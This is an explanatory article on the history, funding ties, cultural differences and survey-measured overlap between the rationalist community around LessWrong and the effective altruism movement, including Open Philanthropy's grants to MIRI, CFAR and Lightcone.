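# Rationalists and effective altruists: how the two communities relate and why their names get confused

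## What the two names mean and how the communities began

The rationalist community and effective altruism (EA) are two overlapping movements that took shape between 2006 and 2012, largely on blogs and forums. Rationalists are people who gather around the website LessWrong and related blogs to study how to think more accurately. Their name does not refer to the rationalism of Descartes. Effective altruists use evidence and reasoning to find what helps others most, and then try to do it. The two groups share founders, funders, staff and a worry about advanced AI. Outsiders often treat their names as interchangeable, especially since the crypto exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022.

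The names refer to different questions, though. Rationalists ask how to think clearly, which means holding beliefs that match the world and choosing actions that achieve their goals, whatever those are. Effective altruists ask how to do the most good. The Oxford philosopher William MacAskill, who co-founded much of the movement, told Wiblin and Harris (2018), in *Will MacAskill fears our descendants will probably see us as moral monsters*, that its members are trying to answer how much good they can do with a significant part of their resources. A person can pursue either question without the other, for example by studying probability only to win at poker, or by giving away half their salary on good evidence without ever reading LessWrong.

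Part of the confusion comes from the word "rational". Almost everybody is in favour of rationality in the ordinary sense of reasoning well, but belonging to the rationalist community depends on what one reads and whom one meets. The community's boundaries are also vague, and the encyclopedia article *Rationalist community* mentions people who describe themselves as "rationalist-adjacent" or "post-rationalist".

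People working on the two questions also use some of the same mathematics. Rationalists treat a probability as a measure of how confident a person is, so "a 10 per cent chance of nuclear war this century" is meaningful even though nobody can rerun the century. Effective altruists use such probabilities to calculate expected value. They multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, add the products, and take the action with the highest total. MacAskill's example was a beer with a 99 per cent chance of being delicious and a 1 per cent chance of killing the drinker. If a good beer is worth 1 and death is worth −V, drinking it is worth 0.99 − 0.01V, which is negative when V is greater than 99. This arithmetic is standard in economics, so a fondness for it is weak evidence that someone belongs to either community.

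Three organisations matter most on the rationalist side. LessWrong is a forum for essays on reasoning and AI, which the nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure now runs. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute, is Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation in Berkeley and works on the risks of AI. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), also in Berkeley, runs workshops on reasoning.

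EA has more organisations than the rationalist community. GiveWell researches charities and recommends the ones where a donation achieves the most. Giving What We Can asks its members to pledge at least 10 per cent of their income. 80,000 Hours advises people on careers that do good. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) builds and supports the EA community. Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is the largest funder associated with EA. Most of its money comes from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

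### From a blog about bias to a vote in Oxford

In November 2006 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson began writing on Overcoming Bias, a group blog about the ways human judgement goes wrong. Yudkowsky's 2007 post there, *Scope Insensitivity*, described how people barely respond to the size of a problem, a bias that matters a good deal for charity. A health programme for Rwandan refugees won far more support when it promised to save 4,500 lives in a camp of 11,000 than in a camp of 250,000. Yudkowsky began his moral with "If you want to be an effective altruist" and advised readers to think about the zeroes on the page as well as the one suffering bird in the photograph.

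According to the EA Forum's *History of effective altruism*, some colleagues in finance formed an informal group to find the best places to give, and found that good data often did not exist. In 2007 two of them, Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, set up GiveWell to do the research full time, with money from the others.

In February 2009, Yudkowsky moved his essays, which readers call the Sequences, to a new community site, LessWrong, and Overcoming Bias became Hanson's own blog. That November, the philosopher Toby Ord launched Giving What We Can in Oxford with MacAskill and Bernadette Young. Ord had calculated that the Fred Hollows Foundation could cure a person of blindness for about £24, and that an academic who kept living like a student could give roughly £1 million over a career, enough to pay for some 42,000 cures. Sixty-four people joined in the first year and pledged a total of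 $21 million.

Some people were already involved in both communities. Julia Wise hosted EA meetups in Boston and went to the LessWrong ones because discussing ideas there was fun. Wise remembers LessWrong as one of the best places to talk about EA ideas before EA had a name. Wise's first post, in 2011, was about what people later called earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job to donate much of the salary. Wise had found the beginnings of EA first and says that felt like coming home, while LessWrong was new, fascinating and somewhat off-putting.

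The name "effective altruism" came out of an effort to register a charity. MacAskill and Ben Todd had quietly launched 80,000 Hours in February 2011, and by August the Oxford group wanted to register it together with Giving What We Can as one charity, so that they could pay staff. They needed a name for the charity and a term for the people involved. Quillette's *How Effective Altruism Lost Its Way* (2023) quotes MacAskill complaining that autumn that the current term was "do-gooder", "and it sucks". Colleagues then spent weeks combining words. The organisers sorted the suggestions into three lists: nouns such as altruist, utilitarian and benetarian; qualifiers such as hardcore, optimal, evidence-based, rational and effective; and words for a body, such as alliance, centre and network. The fifteen finalists included the Alliance for Rational Compassion and the Big Visions Network.

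MacAskill dates the vote to 5 December 2011, and 17 people voted, according to the EA Forum history. "Centre for Effective Altruism" won by a clear margin. MacAskill had pushed for "effective altruism", while Michelle Hutchinson, who was about to join the staff, preferred "rational altruism", a phrase GiveWell continued to use for a while. If Hutchinson's choice had won, the two communities would have had nearly the same name. But this is little evidence of where EA came from, because "rational" was on the list with "optimal" and "evidence-based" as another way of telling people to choose well.

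Nobody planned for the phrase to spread. The founders wanted CEA to be only a legal entity, with no public profile, and MacAskill thought "effective altruism" was too abstract to catch on. Three months after the vote, the blogger Jeff Kaufman still listed eight names in use in *A Name for a Movement?* (2012), and leaned towards "Smart Giving" or "Effective Giving". By February 2013 he noted that the community had settled on "Effective Altruism", and a TED talk by the philosopher Peter Singer, posted that May, introduced the name to a wider public.

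### Karnofsky against the Singularity Institute

While the name was still being settled, GiveWell and the Singularity Institute were arguing publicly. In June 2010 GiveWell (2010) published Karnofsky's view that the Institute was not a strong opportunity for donors, along with his plan to attend its Singularity Summit anyway. (The Singularity is the hypothetical point at which machines overtake human intelligence.) In February 2011 Karnofsky (2011) interviewed the Institute's staff and took notes. Later that year GiveWell (2011) published his exchange with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who defended the Institute's work. On 11 May 2012 Karnofsky (2012) published *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)*, a full explanation of why GiveWell would not recommend the Institute.

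The Institute argued, roughly, that within 20 to 100 years somebody may build a machine far more intelligent than any human, and that it will pursue some goal and nobody will be able to stop it. Most possible goals would be ruinous for people, so researchers must first work out how to give a machine a "Friendly" one. Karnofsky had three objections. First, he thought that even if the Institute finished such a design and 100 of the world's best-qualified people checked the proof, switching the machine on would still carry a more than 90 per cent chance of catastrophe, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them along the way. Second, he thought the Institute had overlooked the difference between an agent, which acts on its own, and a tool such as Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one but does not drive the car. Third, he thought it more than 90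 per cent likely that the distinction between Friendly and unfriendly goals would prove irrelevant to the AI people actually built.

Yudkowsky replied in the comments on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* that calling a system a "tool" in English does not make it much easier to get the mathematics of a safe one right. A system administrator added that in ordinary automation, people soon let a program act on its answers if it answers questions reliably.

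The other half of the post challenged a central claim rationalists make for themselves, that they reason better than other people. Karnofsky had read most of the Sequences, enjoyed them and disagreed with little, but he saw no evidence that the Institute's staff and supporters reasoned better than anyone else. He wanted to see achievements, because pleasant essays on reasoning don't show that their author reasons well, just as pleasant essays on basketball wouldn't show that their author could play. He also pointed to a theft of $118,803 in 2009, more than a fifth of the Institute's budget that year.

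He posted all this only on LessWrong because he thought everyone who would care would see it there. Luke Muehlhauser, the Institute's executive director, had read a draft and agreed that most of the complaints were either correct or ones the Institute had never clearly answered. Several readers were delighted, and one wrote that Karnofsky was the sort of person the Institute needed to hire. Karnofsky praised the supporters' sincere wish to help the world and called reducing existential risk (threats to humanity's survival) a promising cause.

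So the two camps shared an audience but disagreed about where the money should go. Karnofsky wrote of "GiveWell-top-charities supporters and SI supporters", and attributed much of their disagreement to how they treated a tiny chance of an enormous payoff. He rejected the argument that even a small chance that the Institute was right justified donating to it, and noted that Yudkowsky rejected it too.

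They stayed in contact despite the quarrel. The Institute spun off CFAR that year. In 2013 Leverage Research, a Bay Area organisation, held the first EA Summit, a seven-day event where staff of MIRI and CFAR met staff of GiveWell, Giving What We Can and 80,000 Hours. Karnofsky, Tallinn, Singer and the investor Peter Thiel gave keynotes. GiveWell's partnership with Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, took the name Open Philanthropy Project in 2014 and later made grants to MIRI and CFAR. By 2015, when Singer and MacAskill each published a book on EA, the movement had a public audience well beyond the forums.

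### Parent, or sibling?

People who were there disagree about how much of EA came from the rationalists. MacAskill told Wiblin and Harris that the EA community is a confluence of three movements: GiveWell, LessWrong, and the Oxford group around Giving What We Can. He listed LessWrong alongside his own organisation even though he had come to EA through Singer's argument that people in rich countries have a duty to give. He was less flattering about LessWrong on the 80,000 Hours podcast (2022). He recalled that Ord used to argue with people on LessWrong about whether global health was the right priority, and felt that at least the Oxford group was doing something.

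Some effective altruists think EA owes the rationalists more than that. They say EA took its habits of discussion from the rationalists, including stating probabilities and revising them in public, and they compare *Scope Insensitivity* with today's introductions to EA to show the resemblance. The phrase "effective altruist" is weaker evidence of the debt. When a commenter argued that the Oxford group, some of whom read LessWrong, was unlikely to have reinvented the phrase independently, Yudkowsky replied that such coincidences are unsurprising and that calling him its author would give him too much credit.

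On a rival view, both communities grew out of one earlier and looser circle. One piece of evidence is an even older use of the phrase, from January 2003, when a contributor who signed as Anand wrote a page headed "EffectiveAltruism" on the wiki of SL4, a mailing list about the Singularity. Anand argued that $1,000 would do more good spent on bringing about the Singularity than given to an AIDS foundation. Another is Felicifia, a small forum for utilitarians, whose former members include MacAskill, Ord and the AI-risk researcher Carl Shulman. In 2009 a Felicifia user was already ranking causes by "Utility, Attainability, and Obscurity", about four years before Karnofsky wrote of importance, tractability and neglectedness. Readers who have compared the two doubt that Karnofsky saw the earlier version, so similar people may simply have arrived at similar ideas.

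The least friendly version of the common-ancestor view comes from Mollie Gleiberman, a doctoral researcher at Antwerp. *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of 'doing good'* (Gleiberman, 2023) draws on 4,836 public texts, including 849 from the EA Forum, 242 from LessWrong and 106 from Felicifia. A companion paper, Gleiberman's *Effective Altruism* (2023), traces EA's founders to an online subculture of transhumanists (people who hope to use technology to overcome human limits) around Yudkowsky, Hanson, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and others. It calls EA a "Trojan horse" for their programme, with global poverty as the respectable cover. The papers do establish that concern about AI was present early. In 2002 the Singularity Institute was asking donors, "Is there anywhere else where a small donation would do more good?", and in 2012 MacAskill wrote approvingly that newcomers often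 start with poverty or animals and later come to care about existential risk.

This evidence gives weaker support for concealment, since every text in the collection was public. The theory also fits GiveWell badly. Its founders came from finance, and one of them told LessWrong in 2012 that the Institute's work, if it had any effect, would make extinction more likely. A common circle explains the ties between Oxford and LessWrong reasonably well, but GiveWell seems to be a separate source.

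The strongest opposing claim came from a member of the Sydney group, who said the rationalists played no part in EA's early days. Others replied that this was plainly wrong and cited statements by Ord and MacAskill. The first link offered, MacAskill's history of the name, does not mention the rationalists, so one reader asked for the quotations, and people supplied the interviews. The Sydney member explained that from about 2014 the local EA group had held joint events with LessWrong readers, transhumanists and the Science Party, a small political party, mainly to increase attendance. The member added that the rationalists had contributed about as much as the transhumanists.

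That is believable as an account of Sydney, but 2014 was three years after the vote, and another commenter doubted that Sydney had ever been a major centre. It does show that an EA group could run well with only occasional involvement from LessWrong. The same member wanted EA to draw on the older tradition of scientific scepticism, such as the debunking of telekinesis, instead of LessWrong. Someone who looked for good introductory material from that tradition found *Rationally Speaking*, the New York City Skeptics podcast hosted by Julia Galef, a co-founder of CFAR.

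## The case for treating them as one network

Whatever EA owed the rationalists at the start, by 2016 its largest funder was helping to pay the rationalists' bills. Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures publish pages on their grants. The grants to MIRI, CFAR and the LessWrong team, which later became Lightcone Infrastructure, add up to about $27 million. General support accounts for about $25 million of that:

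| Recipient | Date | Amount | Stated purpose or reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 2016 | $500,000 | Support in spite of strong reservations about the research |
| CFAR | July 2016 | $1,035,000 | Workshops that draw people into EA, and better management |
| MIRI | October 2017 | $3,750,000 | A very favourable outside review of one result |
| CFAR | January 2018 | $1,000,000 | Workshops, as a way to grow the EA community |
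| MIRI | February 2019 | $2,652,500 | Research, a fellows programme and internships |
| CFAR | February 2020 | $375,000 | An "exit grant" worth about a year of running costs |
| MIRI | 2020 | $7,703,750 | Research on AI risk |
| LessWrong | About 2020 (two grants) | $760,000 | The site, and the team's other rationalist and EA websites |
| Lightcone | September 2022 | $4,500,000 | The Lightcone offices and LessWrong |
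| Lightcone | October 2023 | $2,960,000 | LessWrong and new projects, plus a $370,000 exit grant for other work |

Most of the rest went to summer programmes for gifted teenagers. Open Philanthropy's *Center for Applied Rationality* lists four grants for these programmes, worth $1.9 million in total.

### What the funder thought it was buying

Before making its first grant to MIRI, Open Philanthropy evaluated MIRI's research. MIRI chose five papers and results from the previous 18 months. Four of them dealt with logical uncertainty, the problem of giving sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too much computing to check. Four technical advisers, seven computer science professors and a graduate student reviewed the papers, and a programme officer, Daniel Dewey, spent about 100 hours trying to understand how the research could make AI safer. They were mostly unimpressed,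 and Open Philanthropy summarised the whole output as about what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years.

Staff therefore decided against giving MIRI $1.5 million a year, which would have closed much of its funding gap, but they still gave $500,000. They doubted their own verdict because few people were qualified to judge such unusual work, and they wanted the field to include researchers who thought differently from everyone else. They also credited MIRI with explaining the value alignment problem (how to give a machine goals that people would want it to have) as early as 2001, when hardly anyone else was paying attention. Part of the money was thanks for the time MIRI's staff had spent on the review.

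The funder considered MIRI part of the EA community and found it "particularly well-aligned with our values". Karnofsky, who had refused to recommend MIRI in 2012, was one of the three people who made that judgement. He and his colleagues could think poorly of MIRI's research and still consider MIRI part of their own community, which is a good reason to treat rationalists and effective altruists as one network.

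The next grant was much larger. A leading machine-learning researcher had written a very positive review of MIRI's work on logical induction, a method for assigning those probabilities. According to *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*, Open Philanthropy was still sceptical of MIRI's research after weighing its advisers' opinions, but it now saw a more solid case that the work might turn out extremely valuable. It aimed to cover about half of MIRI's budget. Open Philanthropy's records show that in 2019 and again in 2020, the Committee for Effective Altruism Support decided how much MIRI, a rationalist organisation, should get.

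CFAR's case is different, because the funder valued its workshops mainly for what participants did afterwards. Open Philanthropy's *Center for Applied Rationality — General Support* attributes the 2016 grant mainly to a belief that the workshops introduced people to the EA community or strengthened their ties with it. The funder's staff rated CFAR's management below their usual standard but liked the results. A CFAR summer programme had recruited researchers for MIRI, and the workshops seemed to have played a significant part in founding the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk. At the end of 2016 CFAR announced that it would focus on improving the thinking of people who work on AI risk.

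This is good evidence that people moved from one community into the other. It is weaker evidence that the communities had the same purpose, since a funder can pay for a course in clear thinking because of where its graduates go to work, even if the teachers have a different goal.

The funder's labels for this work varied. Good Ventures listed the 2022 Lightcone grant under efforts to grow "the EA community", while Open Philanthropy's *Lightcone Infrastructure — General Support* lists the same grant under efforts to grow the community of people focused on global catastrophic risk.

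### Staff, software and Jaan Tallinn

People moved between the organisations too. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the Singularity Institute when Karnofsky criticised it, left in 2015 to do research for GiveWell and the Open Philanthropy Project, and later led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI governance. Paul Christiano, one of the advisers who reviewed MIRI's papers, had collaborated with MIRI, and Open Philanthropy asked for recent work partly to avoid that conflict of interest.

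The EA Forum adopted software that the LessWrong team had written. Open Philanthropy was also paying that team to work on other websites for both communities, so a few programmers in Berkeley maintained the sites where rationalists and effective altruists talked. This is stronger evidence of a single network than shared software alone, since thousands of unrelated websites run on WordPress.

Jaan Tallinn, who had defended the Singularity Institute against GiveWell, became the other important patron. He gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), and Lightcone wrote the software SFF uses to divide up its grants. Tallinn also paid for a scholarship that sent Estonian students to CFAR workshops. Lightcone later started Lightspeed Grants, hoping to let other rich donors give in a similar way. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, says it asked Open Philanthropy to help with the development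 costs and got almost nothing. So the network had at least two sources of money, and the people in charge of them did not always cooperate.

### Rao's "EA formation"

Venkatesh Rao, who has blogged alongside the rationalists for nearly 20 years, thinks ties like these matter more than what people call themselves. *EA Safety* (Rao, 2026) describes a single "EA formation" that includes philanthropy, rationalism, AI safety, AI governance, parts of the AI industry, and longtermism, the view that protecting the far future is a moral priority. Rao calls disputes over membership "scholastic" because EA has no membership cards. He looks instead at whether a person has absorbed a recognisable set of ideas and methods and acts on them.

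Rao also thinks that abstract, numerical reasoning about morality and a strong duty to act on the answer hold the formation together. In Rao's view, members will readily lower their confidence in a claim from 80 per cent to 60, but are much worse at doubting the framework that produced the number, for instance by asking what it treats as valuable or who gave them the right to set priorities.

One advantage of this definition for anyone who studies influence is that it still covers people who drop the EA label. Somebody who stops using the label after a scandal, but keeps making the same grants for the same reasons, is still in the formation.

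However, it blurs two habits that people can have separately. Putting numbers on one's beliefs is the typical LessWrong habit, while acting from a duty to benefit others belongs to EA. A rationalist who only wants to make better forecasts has the first without the second. A donor who gives to GiveWell's top charities every year but has never stated a probability feels the duty and leaves the calculations to others.

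Rao's own history also poses a problem for the theory. His old blog, Ribbonfarm, shared many readers with the rationalists and published guest posts by several of them. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog now called Astral Codex Ten, put it in a corner of a map of the community. Yet Rao stands outside the formation because he rejects its basic ideas. That seems right, but it means that beliefs help determine who belongs, so arguing about membership is less pointless than Rao suggests.

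The MIRI review only partly supports the charge that members never doubt their own framework. Open Philanthropy funded people whose work it thought weak because it accepted that its own judgement might be wrong. But it already knew these dissenters, as its staff had been talking informally with MIRI's for years. Hiring a sceptical computer scientist or a trade unionist to question its priorities would have been a harder test.

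### TESCREAL

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres draw a still wider boundary in *The TESCREAL bundle* (First Monday, 2024), which treats seven outlooks as one family. The acronym stands for transhumanism, extropianism (an early, organised form of transhumanism), singularitarianism, cosmism (which looks forward to minds spreading through space), rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They argue that these outlooks grew out of one another and share adherents and wealthy donors. They trace the family's roots to twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics and argue that its ideals drive the race to build artificial general intelligence, a machine that could do any intellectual task.

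The claim about ancestry is partly right, since some of EA's founders shared early forums with transhumanists, but it does not fit GiveWell. Even where the ancestry is accurate, it does not show what people in the later movements believe. Someone who pays for mosquito nets on GiveWell's advice counts as part of the bundle because it includes effective altruism, yet may have no opinion about artificial intelligence. Blaming the bundle for AI policy therefore partly blames that donor for something they never funded or heard about.

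Shared funders are even less reliable as a guide to shared aims. Good Ventures funds campaigns for farmed chickens, but nobody concludes from this that the campaigners are rationalists. A commenter on *[Linkpost] An update from Good Ventures*, a 2024 discussion on the EA Forum, pointed out that animal groups outside EA were running such campaigns before EA money arrived. In the same discussion, Dustin Moskovitz said that many people in San Francisco resent him and his foundation for supporting Chesa Boudin, a controversial district attorney. Moskovitz had not voted for Boudin, and the foundation had made a 2019 grant for unrelated work to a group that backed Boudin in later years.

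Defenders of the single name can reply that people in a network influence each other regardless of what they call themselves. Open Philanthropy's own account supports this in the case of AI. It wrote that its informal talks with MIRI contributed to its decision to investigate AI risk and eventually to make it a focus area. MIRI, a small group in Berkeley, had a large effect on the biggest budget in EA, and this did not depend on anyone there identifying as an effective altruist.

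This evidence supports a narrower claim than the TESCREAL label implies. The people who worked on AI risk formed a single network in which money, staff and ideas moved freely. The people who worked on malaria or chicken welfare shared a funder with that network but often little else, so a name that covers all of them is poor evidence of what any one of them wants.

### Good Ventures pulls out

In June 2024 the funder, Good Ventures, distinguished between the communities when it announced that it was leaving "a handful of sub-causes" worth less than 5 per cent of its annual grants. Its leaders had added new areas faster than they could give them proper attention, and they wanted to concentrate on work they felt committed to. Good Ventures did not list the sub-causes or mention rationalists, and it insisted that the decision did not reflect on the value of the grantees' work. Berger (2024),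 Open Philanthropy's chief executive, posted the news on the EA Forum on 14 June and apologised to the grantees. He added that depending so heavily on one donor was a structural risk.

Readers worked out the list among themselves. It included wild animals, shrimp and other invertebrates, "digital minds" (research on whether AI systems could matter morally), and much of the rationalist community. Moskovitz and Habryka argued at length about the last of these under Berger's post.

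Moskovitz objected to people treating his decision as a worry about bad publicity. Each grant also took energy, attention and political influence, which he had less of than money. He had first tried to drop individual projects, but he could not tell in advance which ones he would regret, and he did not trust Open Philanthropy's judgement enough to let it choose, so he preferred to give up some good opportunities. Moskovitz, whose money had financed a movement built on expected value, wrote "I don't want to be responsible for that community anymore", even if supporting it seemed to do more good than harm on average.

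Moskovitz objected to a rationalist habit called decoupling, which means judging an idea separately from its social implications and from its holder's other opinions. He thought it had turned into a purity test, and that rationalists welcomed people with fringe views as long as they were right about one unpopular thing. Habryka answered that refusing to dismiss a person over one opinion is very different from inviting them in, and that rationalists are extremely selective about whom they respect.

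Some readers connected this with Manifest, a forecasting conference at Lightcone's venue, Lighthaven, which had just drawn criticism for some attendees' racist views. One commenter thought it unfair to blame the rationalists, because Manifest was hardly more a rationalist event than an EA one, and LessWrong was about as provocative as the EA Forum. Moskovitz disagreed, because he thought rationalists made room for such views even in places where they were guests. His word "guest" implies two communities, and earlier in the exchange he had written that the rationalists did not need to be "inextricably linked" to the other work of Open Philanthropy and EA.

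How Moskovitz carried out the decision supports that reading. Good Ventures was still funding AI safety, but Habryka pointed out that Lightcone could no longer get a grant even though it obviously worked on AI safety. He called the policy a blacklist of a community, and Moskovitz conceded that he had needed to apply it broadly. A common interest in AI was not enough to keep the two sides together. Habryka also wanted distance, because he believed that the combined giving of Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures was bad for the world.

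It is still unclear how much Moskovitz's reputation had to do with the change. In *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures*, a podcast that Elizabeth Van Nostrand co-hosted, Habryka said the change happened between mid-2023 and early 2024. From then on, he said, a project had to be obviously safe for Moskovitz's reputation, because Open Philanthropy's staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions. The hosts warned that the episode was one-sided.

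The split also began earlier than the announcement suggests. CFAR received its exit grant in February 2020, although it got money for a summer programme in 2022. The last MIRI grant also dates from 2020. Open Philanthropy's *Lightcone Infrastructure — General Support (2023)* (2023) included an exit grant for everything Lightcone did apart from LessWrong and new projects. The case for one network is therefore much stronger for 2018 than for 2024.

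The loss soon left Lightcone short of money. At the end of 2024 it had about $200,000 in the bank, and Habryka appealed for $3 million in *The Lightcone is nothing without its people*. He wrote that the organisation's past funders could largely no longer support it, for reasons that had little to do with its cost-effectiveness. Donors gave roughly what he needed, and in 2025 Lightcone spent about $3.1 million of their money, including two years of mortgage interest on Lighthaven. For 2026 it needed another $2 million, and Habryka expected to close Lightcone if it raised less than $1.4 million. Private individuals now provide most of the money. SFF, Tallinn's fund, promised to add 12.5 per cent to the first $2.6 million others gave. CFAR, which had held about 60 workshops by early 2020, began offering a revised programme in 2025.

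In October 2025 Berger reported that Good Ventures would again consider funding work on digital minds, along with some right-of-centre AI policy and research on the long-term future. He did not mention the rationalist community.

Ordinary donors have been slower than the foundations to separate the two communities. During Lightcone's appeal for 2026, an Australian reader who could not get a tax deduction for supporting it asked whether anyone would trade donations. Someone offered to give $1,500 to Lightcone if the Australian gave the same amount to GiveWell.

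## The case for treating them as two communities

People can share a funder and forum software but still have different goals. Those who see two separate communities usually say that rationality is a method and EA is a goal. To show that the method can serve any goal, one LessWrong user imagined a brilliant reasoner who cares only about making paperclips.

The same user invented two charities to explain why effective altruists still need the rationalist method. One runs a donkey sanctuary and sends out a leaflet with a fluffy donkey in a sunny field. The other wants to genetically modify chickens so that they feel no pain, which sounds creepy. People who go by how the descriptions make them feel give to the donkeys. A rationalist asks how a year of happy donkey life compares with a year of happy chicken life, what the modification costs and how many chickens farmers keep. The chicken industry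 is so large that most sensible answers favour the chickens. But rationalists mostly don't need effective altruism in return, because a person can use the method without caring about chickens.

Rationalists and effective altruists seem to differ in their moral views and in how they form and express opinions. An effective altruist asked on the EA Forum how the groups' opinions differ, having noticed that rationalists seemed less concerned about animals and had more faith in blunt honesty. Others answered that rationalists rely less on experts and less often believe that only pleasure and suffering matter. The questioner had also learned that Yudkowsky thinks pigs don't matter morally because he thinks they lack self-awareness. This made the questioner slightly less sure that pigs matter, and less confident that a rationalist solution to AI alignment would protect what they valued.

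These are impressions, and some need qualifying. One answer mentioned cryonics, the practice of freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them. Only 5 per cent of those who answered the question in the 2024 LessWrong census had signed up for it, though another quarter said they would like to.

### Candour and reputation

Julia Wise, who still values the rationalists' ideas but puts EA first, has listed complaints people make about each side. Effective altruists supposedly took key ideas, such as existential risk, from odd corners of the internet while looking down on the people there, and care too much about image and too little about accuracy. Rationalists supposedly prefer navel-gazing to results, tolerate repulsive ideas and behaviour, and waste their "weirdness points", the few strange opinions a group can voice before outsiders stop listening.

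Much of the difference between the two communities is a disagreement about how much candour matters. If a group will lose donors when its members discuss an ugly hypothesis in public, a rationalist is inclined to discuss it anyway, because people who hide some of their thoughts may end up fooling themselves. An effective altruist can object that the lost donations would have bought mosquito nets.

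*Should rationality be a movement?*, a 2019 LessWrong post, records a conversation in which two rationalists explained how concern for reputation might damage a movement. Effective altruists want to have an impact, so their movement has to grow, and to grow it has to protect its reputation. Its organisers therefore give conference slots to important people who may not be careful thinkers, and avoid low-status people who have good ideas. Members start to speak guardedly. The movement's money and status also attract newcomers who want both, and who gain by steering discussions towards convenient conclusions.

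A reader objected that the Singularity Summit, which rationalists had started, treated famous speakers in much the same way. The two rationalists had also said, without data, that most effective altruists who wanted to work on AI safety weren't deeply committed to solving the problem rather than seeming to solve it. Another commenter, who also had no data, found this crazy. The commenter had met nobody more committed than effective altruists and thought rationalists were more likely to be interested only in improving their own lives.

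MacAskill later conceded part of the complaint, writing in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (October 2025) that much of EA had adopted a "PR mentality" after FTX. This is fairly strong evidence, since he co-founded the movement and has no obvious reason to exaggerate the fault. But he was describing a reaction to a scandal, whereas the two rationalists thought in 2019 that growth alone had already caused the damage.

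### A scene and a movement

That conversation had started with the post's author wondering whether EA had done better than the rationalists because it had CEA to build the movement. EA had groups at leading universities and conferences with waiting lists, while LessWrong did not even have a conference in its home town.

The two rationalists doubted that a mass movement was worth having. They pointed out that Scott Alexander's blog, then called Slate Star Codex, had won praise from leading intellectuals even though Alexander had tried to limit the community around it. They also thought that Yudkowsky had influenced Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* more than EA had. They compared research on safe AI to building a nuclear bomb, where a small team of the best scientists would beat a much larger crowd of enthusiasts.

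They added that CFAR's mentors and alumni made up about half of Open Philanthropy's recent hires. The boast was awkward because they wanted to keep their distance from EA, yet they were measuring the rationalists' success by how many of them EA's largest funder employed.

Commenters also questioned how separate the two communities were. One said that the central EA organisations were full of people who read LessWrong or used to. Another thought the best people often belonged to both communities and cared little about either label. This commenter warned that rationality without EA can become a discussion club for clever people, and that EA without rationality can become a group of kind, scrupulous donors who ignore important things.

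Another LessWrong user responded to the point about shared membership by arguing that LessWrong and the EA Forum can have separate cultures even if many people use both. The user noted that the same person will behave differently at Amazon, in Washington politics and at a global-health charity, because each place rewards different conduct. The user added that not everyone in a scene lives up to its ideals, and that they still regularly had to argue against self-deception at rationalist meetups. The user's argument is a good one for counting two communities, because it would hold even if the overlap were large.

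### How large is the overlap?

Three sets of surveys give some idea:

| Survey | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| LessWrong 2024 (279 respondents) | Are you a member of the EA community? | 26.0% yes, 30.6% "sorta", 43.4% no |
| LessWrong 2024 | Are you a member of the LessWrong community? | 45.5% yes, 42.4% "sorta", 12.1% no |
| *ACX Survey Results 2025* (5,975 respondents) | Do you identify as a rationalist? | 12.7% yes, 43.6% "sorta" |
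| *ACX Survey Results 2025* | Do you identify as an effective altruist? | 11.9% yes, 33.5% "sorta" |
| EA Survey | Did you first hear of EA through LessWrong? | 39.1% in 2014, about 7% in 2024 |
| EA Survey | Was LessWrong important in getting you involved? | 44.1% in 2014, about 20% in 2024 |

The survey results depend heavily on how "sorta" answers are counted. About a quarter of the LessWrong respondents belong to EA if "sorta" counts as a no, and 56.6 per cent do if it counts as a yes, so the same answers can show that most rationalists are effective altruists or that most are not. Among readers of Astral Codex Ten (ACX), the choice moves the share of rationalists from 12.7 to 56.3 per cent. Someone who answers "sorta" might go to meetups every month or might only like the blog, so counting only the plain yes answers is a better measure of membership, while the larger figure is a better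 indication of influence.

The ACX percentages also cannot show how many people belong to both groups. The 11.9 per cent who call themselves effective altruists might all be among the 12.7 per cent who call themselves rationalists, or none might be. The organiser of the LessWrong census used ACX readers as a reasonable approximation of "the rationalist community" in *The General Social Survey and the ACX Survey* because the sample was so much larger. That is risky because only about one reader in eight accepts the name without qualification.

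All these surveys suffer from self-selection, because the people who choose to answer may differ from those who don't. The LessWrong census drew 3,083 people in 2016 and only 279 in 2024. *2025 Unofficial LessWrong Census/Survey* (2025), the organiser's invitation to the next one, also encouraged people who felt only "rationalist adjacent" to take part. If more of them do, committed rationalists will make up a smaller share of respondents even if nobody leaves the community.

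Recruiting survey respondents through ACX can exaggerate the blog's role in bringing people to EA. About 15 per cent of respondents to the 2024 EA Survey reached it through ACX. When the researchers left them out, the share who had first heard of EA through the blog fell from 8.4 to 4.6 per cent. Meetups exaggerate the overlap between the communities further. In one straw poll at an ACX meetup, more than half the people were effective altruists, compared with the 11.9 per cent of readers who plainly say they are in the blog's own survey.

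LessWrong's decline as a route into EA is too large for self-selection to explain easily. LessWrong may not be introducing fewer people, though, because its share would also shrink if other routes grew faster. 80,000 Hours introduced 3 to 5 per cent of respondents in 2014 and 2015 and almost 16 per cent in 2024. LessWrong still introduced more of the 2024 respondents than GiveWell and Giving What We Can combined, and with ACX it accounted for about 15 per cent. Far more people call LessWrong important than first heard of EA there, so many effective altruists must find it after hearing of EA. In the other direction, only 5 per cent of the LessWrong respondents had come from an EA site.

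The overlap also looks different from each side. A LessWrong commenter guessed that about a third of rationalists are effective altruists, while about a tenth of effective altruists are rationalists. Because both fractions count the same people, the guess implies that there are a little over three times as many effective altruists as rationalists. A typical gathering of 30 rationalists would then include ten effective altruists, but an EA gathering of the same size would include only three rationalists. A rationalist could therefore see the communities as closely entwined while an effective altruist hardly noticed the connection.

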